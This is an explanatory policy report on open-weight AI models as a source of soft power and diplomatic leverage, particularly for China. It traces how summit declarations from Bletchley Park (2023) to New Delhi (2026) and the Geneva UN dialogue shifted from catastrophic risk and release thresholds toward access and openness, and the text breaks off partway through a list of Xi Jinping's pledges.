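# Open-weight AI models as diplomatic leverage, and the effect on release safety norms

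## What open weights, diplomatic leverage and release norms are

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have published many of them since 2023, usually for free, and people worldwide now build on them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that between August 2024 and August 2025, models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and models from American developers for 15.8%.

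Governments care about these numbers because they see them as a sign of influence. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a paper from the US think tank RAND, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) compare the US and Chinese AI action plans. Both plans call for open models, and the paper treats such models as a growing part of each country's soft power, meaning influence gained through attraction and goodwill rather than force or payment.

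Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can put the model to any harmful use it allows, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Partly for that reason, developers and governments have come to expect someone to check powerful models for dangerous abilities before release. The question is whether the wish to win users, allies and standing abroad weakens that check.

### Weights, and why publishing them is final

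Weights are the numbers that training adjusts until a model performs well, and together they hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model, but the weights alone don't show how to build it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, reserves the term "open-source AI" for systems whose developers also release the training code and describe the training data in enough detail that a skilled person could build a roughly equivalent system. It does not require them to release the data itself. Most models that people loosely call open source do not meet this standard and are only open-weight. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API).

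Intermediate arrangements, such as giving access only to approved researchers, tend to break down once outsiders have a copy of the weights. Meta intended its first LLaMA model, released in early 2023, for approved researchers, but the weights were soon circulating publicly. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite the episode to explain why they count a model as open whenever its weights are widely available, regardless of who the licence allows to use it.

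A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. The developer and the hosting site can stop further downloads, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem of managing open-weight risks. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with the Chinese lab Z.AI, which itself publishes open-weight models.

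A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its means of preventing misuse. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes the losses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, ban the people responsible, strengthen protections as weaknesses are found, and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends all of these options. The remaining protection is whatever the developer trained into the model, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and users who hold the weights can often remove it. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident, and Tse and colleagues point to research in which ordinary, well-meant retraining on harmless data did so. Later fixes protect only the users who choose to install them.

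Many people, however, run open models through commercial hosting companies. These companies know which models they host and could help the developer monitor their use. Users also find ways around the protections on closed models, so Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe simply because it is closed.

The same properties explain why people want these models. A user who runs a model privately sends no data to the provider, and the provider cannot alter or discontinue it. This appeals to governments pursuing sovereign AI, meaning AI under their own control, often on local hardware. It makes an open model a good offering to a foreign state, but it also makes the model hard to control.

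### The main release norms

A release norm is a shared expectation about what a developer does before publishing a model. Four such expectations come up repeatedly.

The most basic release norm is testing for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model gives real help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An open-weight model needs a harder test than a closed one because malicious users can retrain it. Before OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained them adversarially to see what such users might be able to do with them. It also postponed the release for safety reasons, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) interprets the delay as a possible precedent and a sign of a growing norm.

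Capability thresholds determine how developers act on test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the typical company framework as a set of if-then commitments, under which the developer takes specified safety or security measures if a model reaches a predefined level of ability. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold must be lower for an open model than for a closed one, because an open model lacks the monitoring and access controls that reduce some of a closed model's risk. This is a striking position for a lab that relies on open release to endorse, although a framework is a promise about future conduct and shows little about past releases.

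In a staged release, a developer gives access to a few people first and widens it later. The classic case is OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, whose largest version came out 264 days after the announcement. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) contrasts it with Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and gpt-oss, whose weights were all released on the day they were announced. Commey also shows that early access protects people only if the chosen defenders put their fixes in place before attackers obtain a comparable tool elsewhere. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time, and even an unlimited one would succeed only one time in nine.

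The last norm is publishing a safety report, and practice varies widely. Moonshot AI, a Beijing lab, released a technical report with a section on safety evaluations two and a half weeks after launching its Kimi K2 model. DeepSeek's report on R1 came out within two days of the model, but a 12-page safety report followed only months later, with the peer-reviewed version of the paper. A late report still informs users, but it cannot show that anyone looked at the results before deciding to release the model.

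None of the four has much force except where law now requires something similar. As recently as 2024, Kapoor and colleagues observed that it was unclear how responsibility for safety was divided between the developer and the user of an open model, and that there were no established norms for dividing it.

### From a free download to influence

Diplomatic leverage is a state's ability to win concessions, support or alignment from other states because they value or depend on something it supplies. Soft power rests instead on being liked. A free model can produce either.

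Releasing open models can earn a country goodwill. The Chinese government presents open models as part of an equal right of all countries to develop and use AI, and contrasts its offer with American export controls and closed systems. Companies gain goodwill too. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that contributing to open source "earns us respect". But goodwill creates no obligation, so a country can use a free model and still vote as it pleases.

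Dependence is a firmer basis for leverage. Countries can keep using a model they have downloaded without the supplier's consent, but Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that they can come to depend on the next release. Models age quickly, and a ministry that has built its services on one family of models will want the successor. The supplier's bargaining power then depends on how soon others can offer a substitute. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, estimate the effect of a Chinese cut-off. If other countries' labs could match the missing models within months, China would only lose its users. If they needed 12 to 18 months, China would have real leverage in the meantime, above all over developing countries that had built on its models. Sharma judges present dependence to be shallow because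 ministries can still move to an American model by the next quarter.

A third source of leverage is the products that adopters buy alongside the model. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, gives away its Qwen models and sells the cloud computing on which many customers run them. Its cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September quarter of 2025, and Kotasthane and colleagues attribute a significant part of that growth to developers who build on Qwen. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a data format that it said suited the next generation of Chinese-made chips, which could in time draw the model's users towards those chips. Sharma sees a repeat of Huawei's success in telecoms equipment, with a cheap initial product and expensive products around it. So far the pull towards Chinese chips is weak, because moving a Chinese model onto American chips takes only days.

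Wide use can also shape technical standards. In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) warns that American labs could keep a narrow lead in capability and still lose the power to set the field's norms. A 2026 article on the law and policy site Just Security predicts that whichever country's models everyone else builds on will have lasting influence over security, standards and interoperability.

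Finally, a state can gather supporters around the offer. In July 2026 Xi Jinping announced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body of 29 countries, and pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries. Kotasthane and colleagues expect China eventually to offer members technical help and computing power that non-members do not get, which would turn access to models into diplomatic leverage.

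The evidence that any of these routes works is weaker than people's confidence in them suggests. Download counts measure only reach, and nobody has a complete count of that because users run open models on their own machines. Neither Sharma nor Kotasthane and colleagues name a government that has conceded something to keep its access to a free model. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), another RAND study, finds that China engages more countries on AI, and earlier, than the United States does. Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that this sways everyday users, though it may matter for agreements between governments and for large corporate deals. Release decisions, however, depend more on expected influence than on actual influence, because a government or company may take risks for influence it never gains.

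### Marginal risk

The main argument that those risks are small relies on the idea of marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor and colleagues set out the standard six steps for assessing it. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, gives evidence of what open models add to the risk, assesses how easy it would be to build new defences, and states the assumptions. They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from scam emails to bioweapons, and found six of the studies incomplete.

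The method does not always favour release. The team judged the added risk of open models to be low at the time for the automated discovery of software flaws, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users can adapt an open image model to a particular person and run it on a phone. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness.

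People can agree on the concept and still choose different baselines, and the baseline often decides the answer. In OpenAI's assessment, gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Models that DeepSeek and Moonshot had already published did about as well. The release added almost nothing compared with those models, but it might have added a good deal compared with a world in which only closed models had that knowledge.

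The choice matters more over a series of releases. Each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten developers in a row can truthfully report a negligible increase in risk while the total risk climbs. The baseline is also changing quickly. On UK AISI's cyber tests, the best open models now trail closed ones by four to seven months. The 2024 judgement about software flaws was about far weaker systems.

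A release also increases some groups' abilities more than others'. In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute for a withheld model at some rate λ per year. If the model is worth q to the group, releasing it now adds q × e^(−λt) to what the group can expect to have after t years. With Commey's illustrative rates (0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders) and q set to 1 for everyone, release adds about 0.39 for the attackers after one year and 0.50 for the defenders. Casual wrongdoers, who have almost no other way to get such a tool, gain nearly the full 1. A release can therefore change little for a hostile intelligence service and a lot for an individual with a grudge, so an argument about release needs to consider both.

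The framework's creators acknowledge that it does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risk or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The measurements are also weak. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the extra risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how diplomatic gain could tip a decision. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration.

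Suppose a release brings the releaser a commercial gain C and a diplomatic gain D. It adds a probability p of some harm of size H, and the releaser bears a share s of that harm, with everyone else bearing the rest. Release then pays the releaser when

C + D > s × p × H.

Let C = 2, s = 0.5 and H = 100.

| Case | Releaser's gain (C + D) | Releaser's expected loss (s × p × H) | Does release pay? | Total expected harm (p × H) |
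|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05, D = 0 | 2 | 2.5 | No | 5 |
| p = 0.05, D = 1 | 3 | 2.5 | Yes | 5 |
| p = 0.01, D = 0 | 2 | 0.5 | Yes | 1 |

In the first case, the releaser holds back. In the second, one unit of diplomatic gain leads it to release the model, although the model is just as dangerous and the expected harm of 5 exceeds the releaser's total gain. The world is worse off unless other people get more than 2 units of benefit from the model. In the third case, a comparable open model is already available, so the release adds little risk and is worthwhile for the releaser even without any diplomatic gain.

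With these numbers, D = 1 changes the outcome only when p is between 0.04 and 0.06. Below that range the release goes ahead anyway, and above it D = 1 is too small to change the decision. So influence can be a real motive in many releases but decisive in few of them. The outcome also depends heavily on the share s. At s = 0.3, the releaser's expected loss in the first case falls to 1.5, and the commercial gain alone is enough for the release to go ahead.

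The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers bear only some of the potential harm from the risks they create. Commey makes the same assumption in his model and concludes that labs may release either too freely or too little. A lab may release too freely when openness spreads its products or undercuts a rival's, while other people suffer the harm from misuse. A lab that relies on subscriptions may withhold too much, because it keeps the income from restricting access and ignores the defenders it shuts out.

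In the formula, C usually goes to a company and D to a state, so D affects the decision only if the state passes some of it on through subsidies, contracts, political favour or pressure. DeepSeek seems to have reached its breakthrough with little or no direct state support. China's premier invited its founder to a high-level symposium only after the company's V3 model had attracted wide attention.

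Release norms affect the calculation through testing, which is how a releaser learns p, and through a threshold, which stops a release above a certain level of danger however large C and D are. The pursuit of influence could weaken both, by shortening the tests and raising the threshold.

### Rival explanations and three questions

Several other forces push towards openness, and each could produce the same behaviour. The most obvious is commercial strategy. Kotasthane and colleagues find five motives behind Chinese openness, and only one, prestige and influence, concerns foreign policy. The others are cheap training, the wish to undercut American rivals' prices, plentiful state-directed capital, and sales of cloud services. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said in March 2024 that it would probably be irrational for a company to open a leading model, and that companies lagging behind might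 open theirs to stir things up. By August 2025 Moonshot had opened Kimi K2, and Yang described the choice as a mixture of conviction and market tactics that helped to find customers.

A second explanation is that American export controls leave Chinese labs without enough chips to serve millions of users, so they publish the weights and let others run the models. Luong leaves open whether China's approach is a preference or an adaptation to necessity. Kotasthane and colleagues reject the chip shortage as the main cause. They cite spare capacity at Chinese cloud providers, and they note that Alibaba, which has the most computing power in China, has been the most prolific publisher of open weights. The Alibaba example is the weaker evidence, because the company has a cloud business to promote and would publish with or without a shortage. It also reveals little about start-ups that own no data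 centres. Stronger evidence is that several smaller labs first tried to keep their models closed and charge for access, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they lacked the chips to serve users.

A developer may skip a safety check because the marginal risk of release is low. If equally capable models are already in circulation, the developer may test lightly because it reasonably believes there is little to find, without any diplomatic motive.

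By contrast, Meinhardt and colleagues argue that the release of R1 in January 2025, and the Chinese models that followed, probably made Americans more willing to accept the risks of open weights in order to compete with China. Their evidence is mainly the order of events, and they concede that some of the policy shifts were already under way.

Three questions help to separate these explanations, case by case.

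1. Did anyone assess the risk before release? Good evidence is a test for dangerous abilities that dates from before the weights went out. A safety report that appears months later leaves the matter open.
2. Could the result have stopped the release? A threshold announced in advance counts in favour, and so does a developer's record of having delayed or withheld a model. A test whose outcome nobody had agreed to act on counts for much less.
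3. Was influence abroad a stated reason for openness? Speeches, strategies and company statements can answer this, with the caution that people state the motives that flatter them. A company may talk of sharing with the world when it wants cloud customers, and a government may claim a strategy that its companies stumbled into.

Answering no to the first two questions and yes to the third would be consistent with the suspicion that the pursuit of diplomatic influence displaces safety checks. A harmless release could produce the same answers, so each case also needs an estimate of what the model added to the tools already available.

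## Summit declarations on openness and safety, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

AI summits at Bletchley Park (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) each produced a declaration, and the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The declarations are not binding, but they show which expectations states will endorse in public, so government support for checking models before release, or a retreat from it, is likely to appear there. Over time, their focus has shifted from mostly dangerous models to mostly access to useful ones.

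### Bletchley Park, 2023

At the first meeting, which the UK called the AI Safety Summit, twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil and Kenya, and New Zealand added its name a year later.

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It said that developers of frontier models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to explain how they would measure and limit harmful abilities. But it set no level of danger at which a developer should hold a model back. It also did not mention open models,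 although Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 that summer.

The signatories already wanted to bridge the digital divide between people with access to digital technology and people without it, and to help developing countries build AI capacity.

On the second day a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and several companies, including Meta and the French developer Mistral, both of which publish open weights. China was not in the group. Four major developers agreed to let the UK's new AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given access by late April 2024.

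The Bletchley summit also started a scientific review of the capabilities and risks of frontier models. The review, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, became the *International AI Safety Report*.

### Seoul, 2024, and the company commitments

Governments signed two main texts in Seoul, which the Australian Government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on safety science, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer Ministerial Statement. China signed neither text, nor did Brazil or Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley.

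The ministers dropped the word "catastrophic" but were more specific about danger than the Bletchley signatories had been. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave real help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. They planned to identify thresholds for such risks and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. Their criteria for judging a model included its reach and how well its safeguards withstand attack, both of which matter a great deal for open weights. The statement covers "publicly available" models, which could include open-weight ones, but does not discuss them separately.

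The most demanding text was a set of voluntary promises from 16 companies developing AI, which the British and South Korean governments announced. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The central promises form a sequence.

1. The company assesses a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment. It considers what the model can do and how well its safeguards work against foreseeable misuse.
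2. It sets thresholds, meaning levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It explains how it chose them, gives concrete examples, and checks whether a model has crossed them or is getting close.
3. It explains which safety and security measures will keep the risk below the thresholds.
4. It decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It continues only if the risk that remains after safeguards stays below the line. In the extreme case it does not develop or deploy the model at all.
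5. It publishes all this as a safety framework before the summit in France in February 2025, and afterwards reports on how it is carrying the framework out.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the 2024 Seoul summit, were the clearest international statement of the norm that capability thresholds should govern release. They mention model weights only in a promise by companies to protect "unreleased" weights, mainly against theft, and include no separate rule for developers that intend to publish them.

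In principle the fourth step is still stricter for open models. Suppose a company has defined serious help to a novice with a biological weapon as intolerable, and tests show that its new model could give such help. The company may reasonably conclude that it can offer the model through its own service, where its safeguards keep the remaining risk below the threshold. Publishing the weights would remove most of those safeguards and leave the risk close to its original level, at which the company has promised not to release the model.

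Several features of the commitments weaken that conclusion. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides which safeguards count, with no outside judge or penalty. The commitments also apply only to frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced models available. The best open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so a developer could argue that its open model falls outside the commitments. Companies are also to set thresholds with input from their home governments, so a government that wants its national models to spread abroad would have a say in how much danger is too much. There is no sign in the summit texts that any government has used this influence to help its models spread, but the commitments contain nothing to prevent it.

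Several of the 16 companies publish open weights, most clearly Meta, Mistral, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and Beijing's Zhipu.ai (now Z.AI). Google and IBM also release some open models. Zhipu signed although the Chinese government had not joined the Seoul texts. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the other Chinese labs whose open models have spread furthest, were not among the original signatories. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

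Not all the companies kept their promise to publish a framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the Paris summit, and Meta followed about a week before it. Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute had not published one by then. Z.AI's framework for open weights, written with Concordia AI, came out in 2026, more than a year after the deadline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025, so the Seoul process changed what developers put in writing. It worked less well for the developers that rely most on open release, for whom step four matters most.

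### Paris, 2025

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet was the first summit declaration to endorse open models. The signatories organised their work around science, policy standards and practical solutions, with the solutions "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". They also wanted to reduce digital divides and avoid market concentration, both of which open models could help to do.

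They said much less about AI's dangers. They praised Bletchley and Seoul, noted the companies' voluntary commitments, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information. They did not mention biological weapons or loss of human control, nor did they include the threshold proposals that the Seoul ministers had hoped to have ready.

An early list of signatories from the Prime Minister of Canada's office (2025) has 58 countries, including China, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action, an environmental news and events organisation, later counted 61 countries. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

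Britain and the United States refused to sign for different reasons. A British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. The American government gave no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Neither government objected to the passage on open models.

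The summit's signatories also announced a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support shared work on data, model development, openness, auditing and computing power. It began as a foundation, Current AI, with about $400 million in initial commitments from the French government, charities and companies including Google, and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. A second body, Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), started with about $27 million to build free, open-source tools for online safety, especially for protecting children. ROOST treats openness as a way of spreading safeguards. Neither body tests frontier models for dangerous abilities before release.

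The offer appealed to countries without a large AI industry. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned the summit against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", according to the UN text of his speech.

### New Delhi, 2026

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, on 18 and 19 February 2026. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the copy on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, as endorsers. The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations.

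The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "harm" or "frontier". A short passage on secure and trusted AI notes that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important, and endorses "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and appropriate policy frameworks. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

The New Delhi declaration mentions openness cautiously, saying that open-source AI applications "and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" can help AI systems to scale and adapt. This is weaker than the Paris wording, because it concerns applications and treats openness as one of several ways to make AI accessible. Affordable access was the larger theme, and the signatories took note of a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to basic AI resources. The declarations came to emphasize access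 more, with open models as one way to provide it, but their support for openness did not rise steadily from summit to summit.

The companies' promises also changed. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes the first of two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, under which developers work together to produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. That evidence would be useful, but it comes from models already in use, whereas the Seoul commitments were about whether to deploy a model at all.

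Fortune (2026) judged that the week produced substantial investment but fewer binding commitments. Many participants had hoped that middle powers, the states outside the US-Chinese contest, could shape AI for themselves. A voluntary declaration that both the US and China could sign gave those states few commitments to hold either country to.

The UK's endorsement of the New Delhi text is hard to reconcile with its refusal to sign the Paris statement. It had faulted the Paris statement for its treatment of national security, yet a year later it accepted a text that said even less about it. Its priorities may have changed, or security may never have been its only reason for refusing. The American endorsement is easier to explain, because the New Delhi text dropped the Paris references to human rights, gender equality and a UN dialogue on AI governance, and its wording on security suited an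 administration that opposed new regulation.

### Geneva, 2026

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and its first session was held on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, reports participants from nearly 170 states. The session produced no declaration for states to sign. Its official output is an 18-page summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They released it on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

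The General Assembly had asked the Dialogue to discuss both safe AI and open models, but the United Nations programme put them in different sessions. Open-source software, open data and open models came under "Bridging AI divides", along with capacity-building and access. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI came under a separate theme that also covered the compatibility of national rules. Delegates were therefore likely to discuss open models as a benefit for poorer countries, and no session was specifically assigned to discuss how to check such models before release.

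The UN Innovation Network's page *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs observed. States saw great promise in AI for development, wanted to close the gaps in computing power, data and skills, wanted to protect human rights and above all children, and accepted that nobody can govern AI alone. The four areas did not include open models or dangerous capabilities.

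*综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, covers a presentation by Song Haitao, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai and sits on the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Song recommended open-source AI to developing countries because they could adapt it to local needs, in line with the offer China was making to ministers at the time. He also said that these countries generally lack the capacity to evaluate AI systems and audit their safety. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports that Urvashi Aneja, an Indian researcher, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides. If the adopting country cannot test a model, the developer's check before release may be the only one. Access and safety are closely connected in this case, although the programme treated them as separate subjects.

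### Did attention move from catastrophic risk to access?

The wording of the texts suggests that it did.

| Text | Who agreed | Dangers it names | Open models | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Catastrophic harm, with cybersecurity and biotechnology as chief concerns | Nothing | Testing, with no stopping point |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | Nothing specific | A plan to identify thresholds |
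| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Severe risks, which each company defines | Only "unreleased" weights | No deployment above the threshold |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US and UK | Risks to the integrity of information | A focus of the signatories' work | Nothing |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 87 countries and two organisations at first | "Potential security aspects" | Open-source applications, "where appropriate" | Voluntary measures by industry |
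| Geneva co-chairs' areas of agreement, 2026 | No signatories | Harm to children and to human rights | Nothing among the four areas | Nothing |

The most obvious other explanation for the pattern is broader membership, since more signatories usually means vaguer wording. The Center on International Cooperation makes this point about the UN, where universal membership gives the forum its legitimacy but makes real agreement harder. The summits partly fit this explanation, as the most precise government text came from the 27 countries at Seoul and the vaguest from the 87 at New Delhi. But newcomers cannot be the whole explanation, because 26 of the 28 countries that warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley also endorsed the New Delhi text (Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the embassy's list). The 26 had not publicly withdrawn their earlier warning, but they were willing to sign a declaration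 that left it out.

The host also matters because it chooses the theme. Britain held a safety summit, France an action summit and India an impact summit. South Korea's summit, in May 2024, was intermediate, with leaders treating safety, innovation and inclusivity as equal goals. The move away from a focus on safety alone had therefore begun eight months before DeepSeek released R1, so competition with Chinese open models may have sped it up but cannot have started it.

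American policy is the third explanation. The Biden administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul. The Trump administration refused to sign in Paris three weeks after taking office, and it sent only working-level officials to Geneva, according to the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Because the United States hosts most of the leading developers, its absence can make ambitious language on release pointless, so summit hosts who want an American signature have a reason to leave such language out.

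Safety work also continued outside the declarations. The Seoul leaders had called for an international network of testing institutes, and governments launched one in San Francisco in November 2024. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced it would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, adding to its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025 and again in February 2026, shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits. At the UN, Guterres named safety and red lines among four priorities for the future, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute that covers UN meetings. The headline of UN News' preview of the Geneva session, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), used the same vocabulary as Bletchley.

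Tanner and colleagues offer the best evidence on different groups' priorities. In more than 1,500 written submissions to the UN before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Interest in safety therefore persisted between 2023 and 2026, even as governments came to treat access as more urgent in the texts they agreed together. Scientists, testing institutes and some companies continued to work on AI's dangers. The G7 group of rich democracies followed a similar pattern in 2026. Officials updated its reporting framework for AI developers in May, but the leaders' texts in June did not mention the process.

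The work that continued only partly makes up for what the declarations lost. The Paris and New Delhi signatories did not cite the *International AI Safety Report*, although the Seoul ministers had looked forward to it as a basis for action. None of the five developers with CAISI agreements is Chinese, and Chinese developers had a larger share of open-model downloads than American ones in the year to August 2025. Government institutes therefore have the weakest pre-release testing where open release is most common.

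It is harder to show that a wish for influence caused the change. A host that supports openness in a non-binding text gives up very little and pleases many governments, while a threshold would constrain some country's companies. That is a plausible incentive, but France and India could also have wanted cheaper access and less dependence on a few American firms for their own sakes. The later declarations also dropped the earlier language on danger without adding any promise to publish weights, and nothing in them shows a government trading a safety check for influence.

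### The three questions

The Bletchley signatories called for safety testing in general, and the Seoul companies promised to assess risk before deployment. The Paris and New Delhi signatories praised openness or access but did not ask for risk checks on the models they wanted to spread.

The result could have stopped the release only under the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to hold back a model if they could not keep its risk below their own thresholds. That promise is voluntary, and a developer can argue that it does not cover an open model behind the frontier.

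The stated reasons for openness were development, smaller digital divides and less market concentration. Influence abroad was not among them, so any wish for it has to be inferred from who promoted the language and who benefited.

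## China's offer of open models and its debate over restricting them

China endorsed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. Its government also presents models that anyone can download as a benefit to developing countries, and it has backed them with training places and a new Shanghai-based organisation, WAICO. Since the summer of 2026, however, Chinese officials have been discussing whether foreigners should have access to the country's most capable models.

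### How the offer took shape

In January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 showed that Chinese labs were closer to the frontier than most people abroad had assumed. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, suspects that it also surprised many Chinese officials.

Chinese officials now apply the slogan "open source and openness" to such models, but Webster, a Stanford researcher on Chinese technology policy, traces it to China's national AI plan of 2017, which predates today's language models. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, encouraged open-source AI in a single line and criticised unnamed countries for "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan,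 2026) describes a pitch that has barely changed in more than three years, in which China is the cooperative partner that helps others build their own capabilities, in implied contrast to the United States. Chinese diplomats were therefore already making this argument before R1 gave them a model that developers abroad wanted.

Premier Li Qiang first proposed WAICO in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same event, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025). One of the plan's principles, quoted in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), is to help the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI".

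A year later, in July 2026, Chinese officials made the offer in person at the AI for Good summit, which the UN's telecommunications agency held in Geneva around the time of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026), a Semafor news report, describes a large Chinese delegation and few senior Americans. The Group of Friends of Global Governance, a Chinese-led alliance formed in 2025, held a session there for ministers from countries including Pakistan, Russia and Zambia. Dozens of Chinese officials and executives explained how open-source AI could help the ministers' economies. The timing helped them because in June the US government had abruptly cut off foreign users from the most capable models of the American company Anthropic.

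Wang Jian, who designed Alibaba's cloud business and now runs a government-backed research institute, told Semafor that Chinese AI could be a "resource" for other countries, much as energy is. The comparison fits online services better than downloaded weights, because users of online services depend on continued supply, as gas importers do.

Xi addressed the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the first time he had attended in person, and Sheehan calls the speech his most detailed discussion of AI to date. Its first theme was openness, and Xi called on countries to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source". The others were security, respect for different cultures, and global governance. He also made three specific promises to developing countries:

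- 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years;
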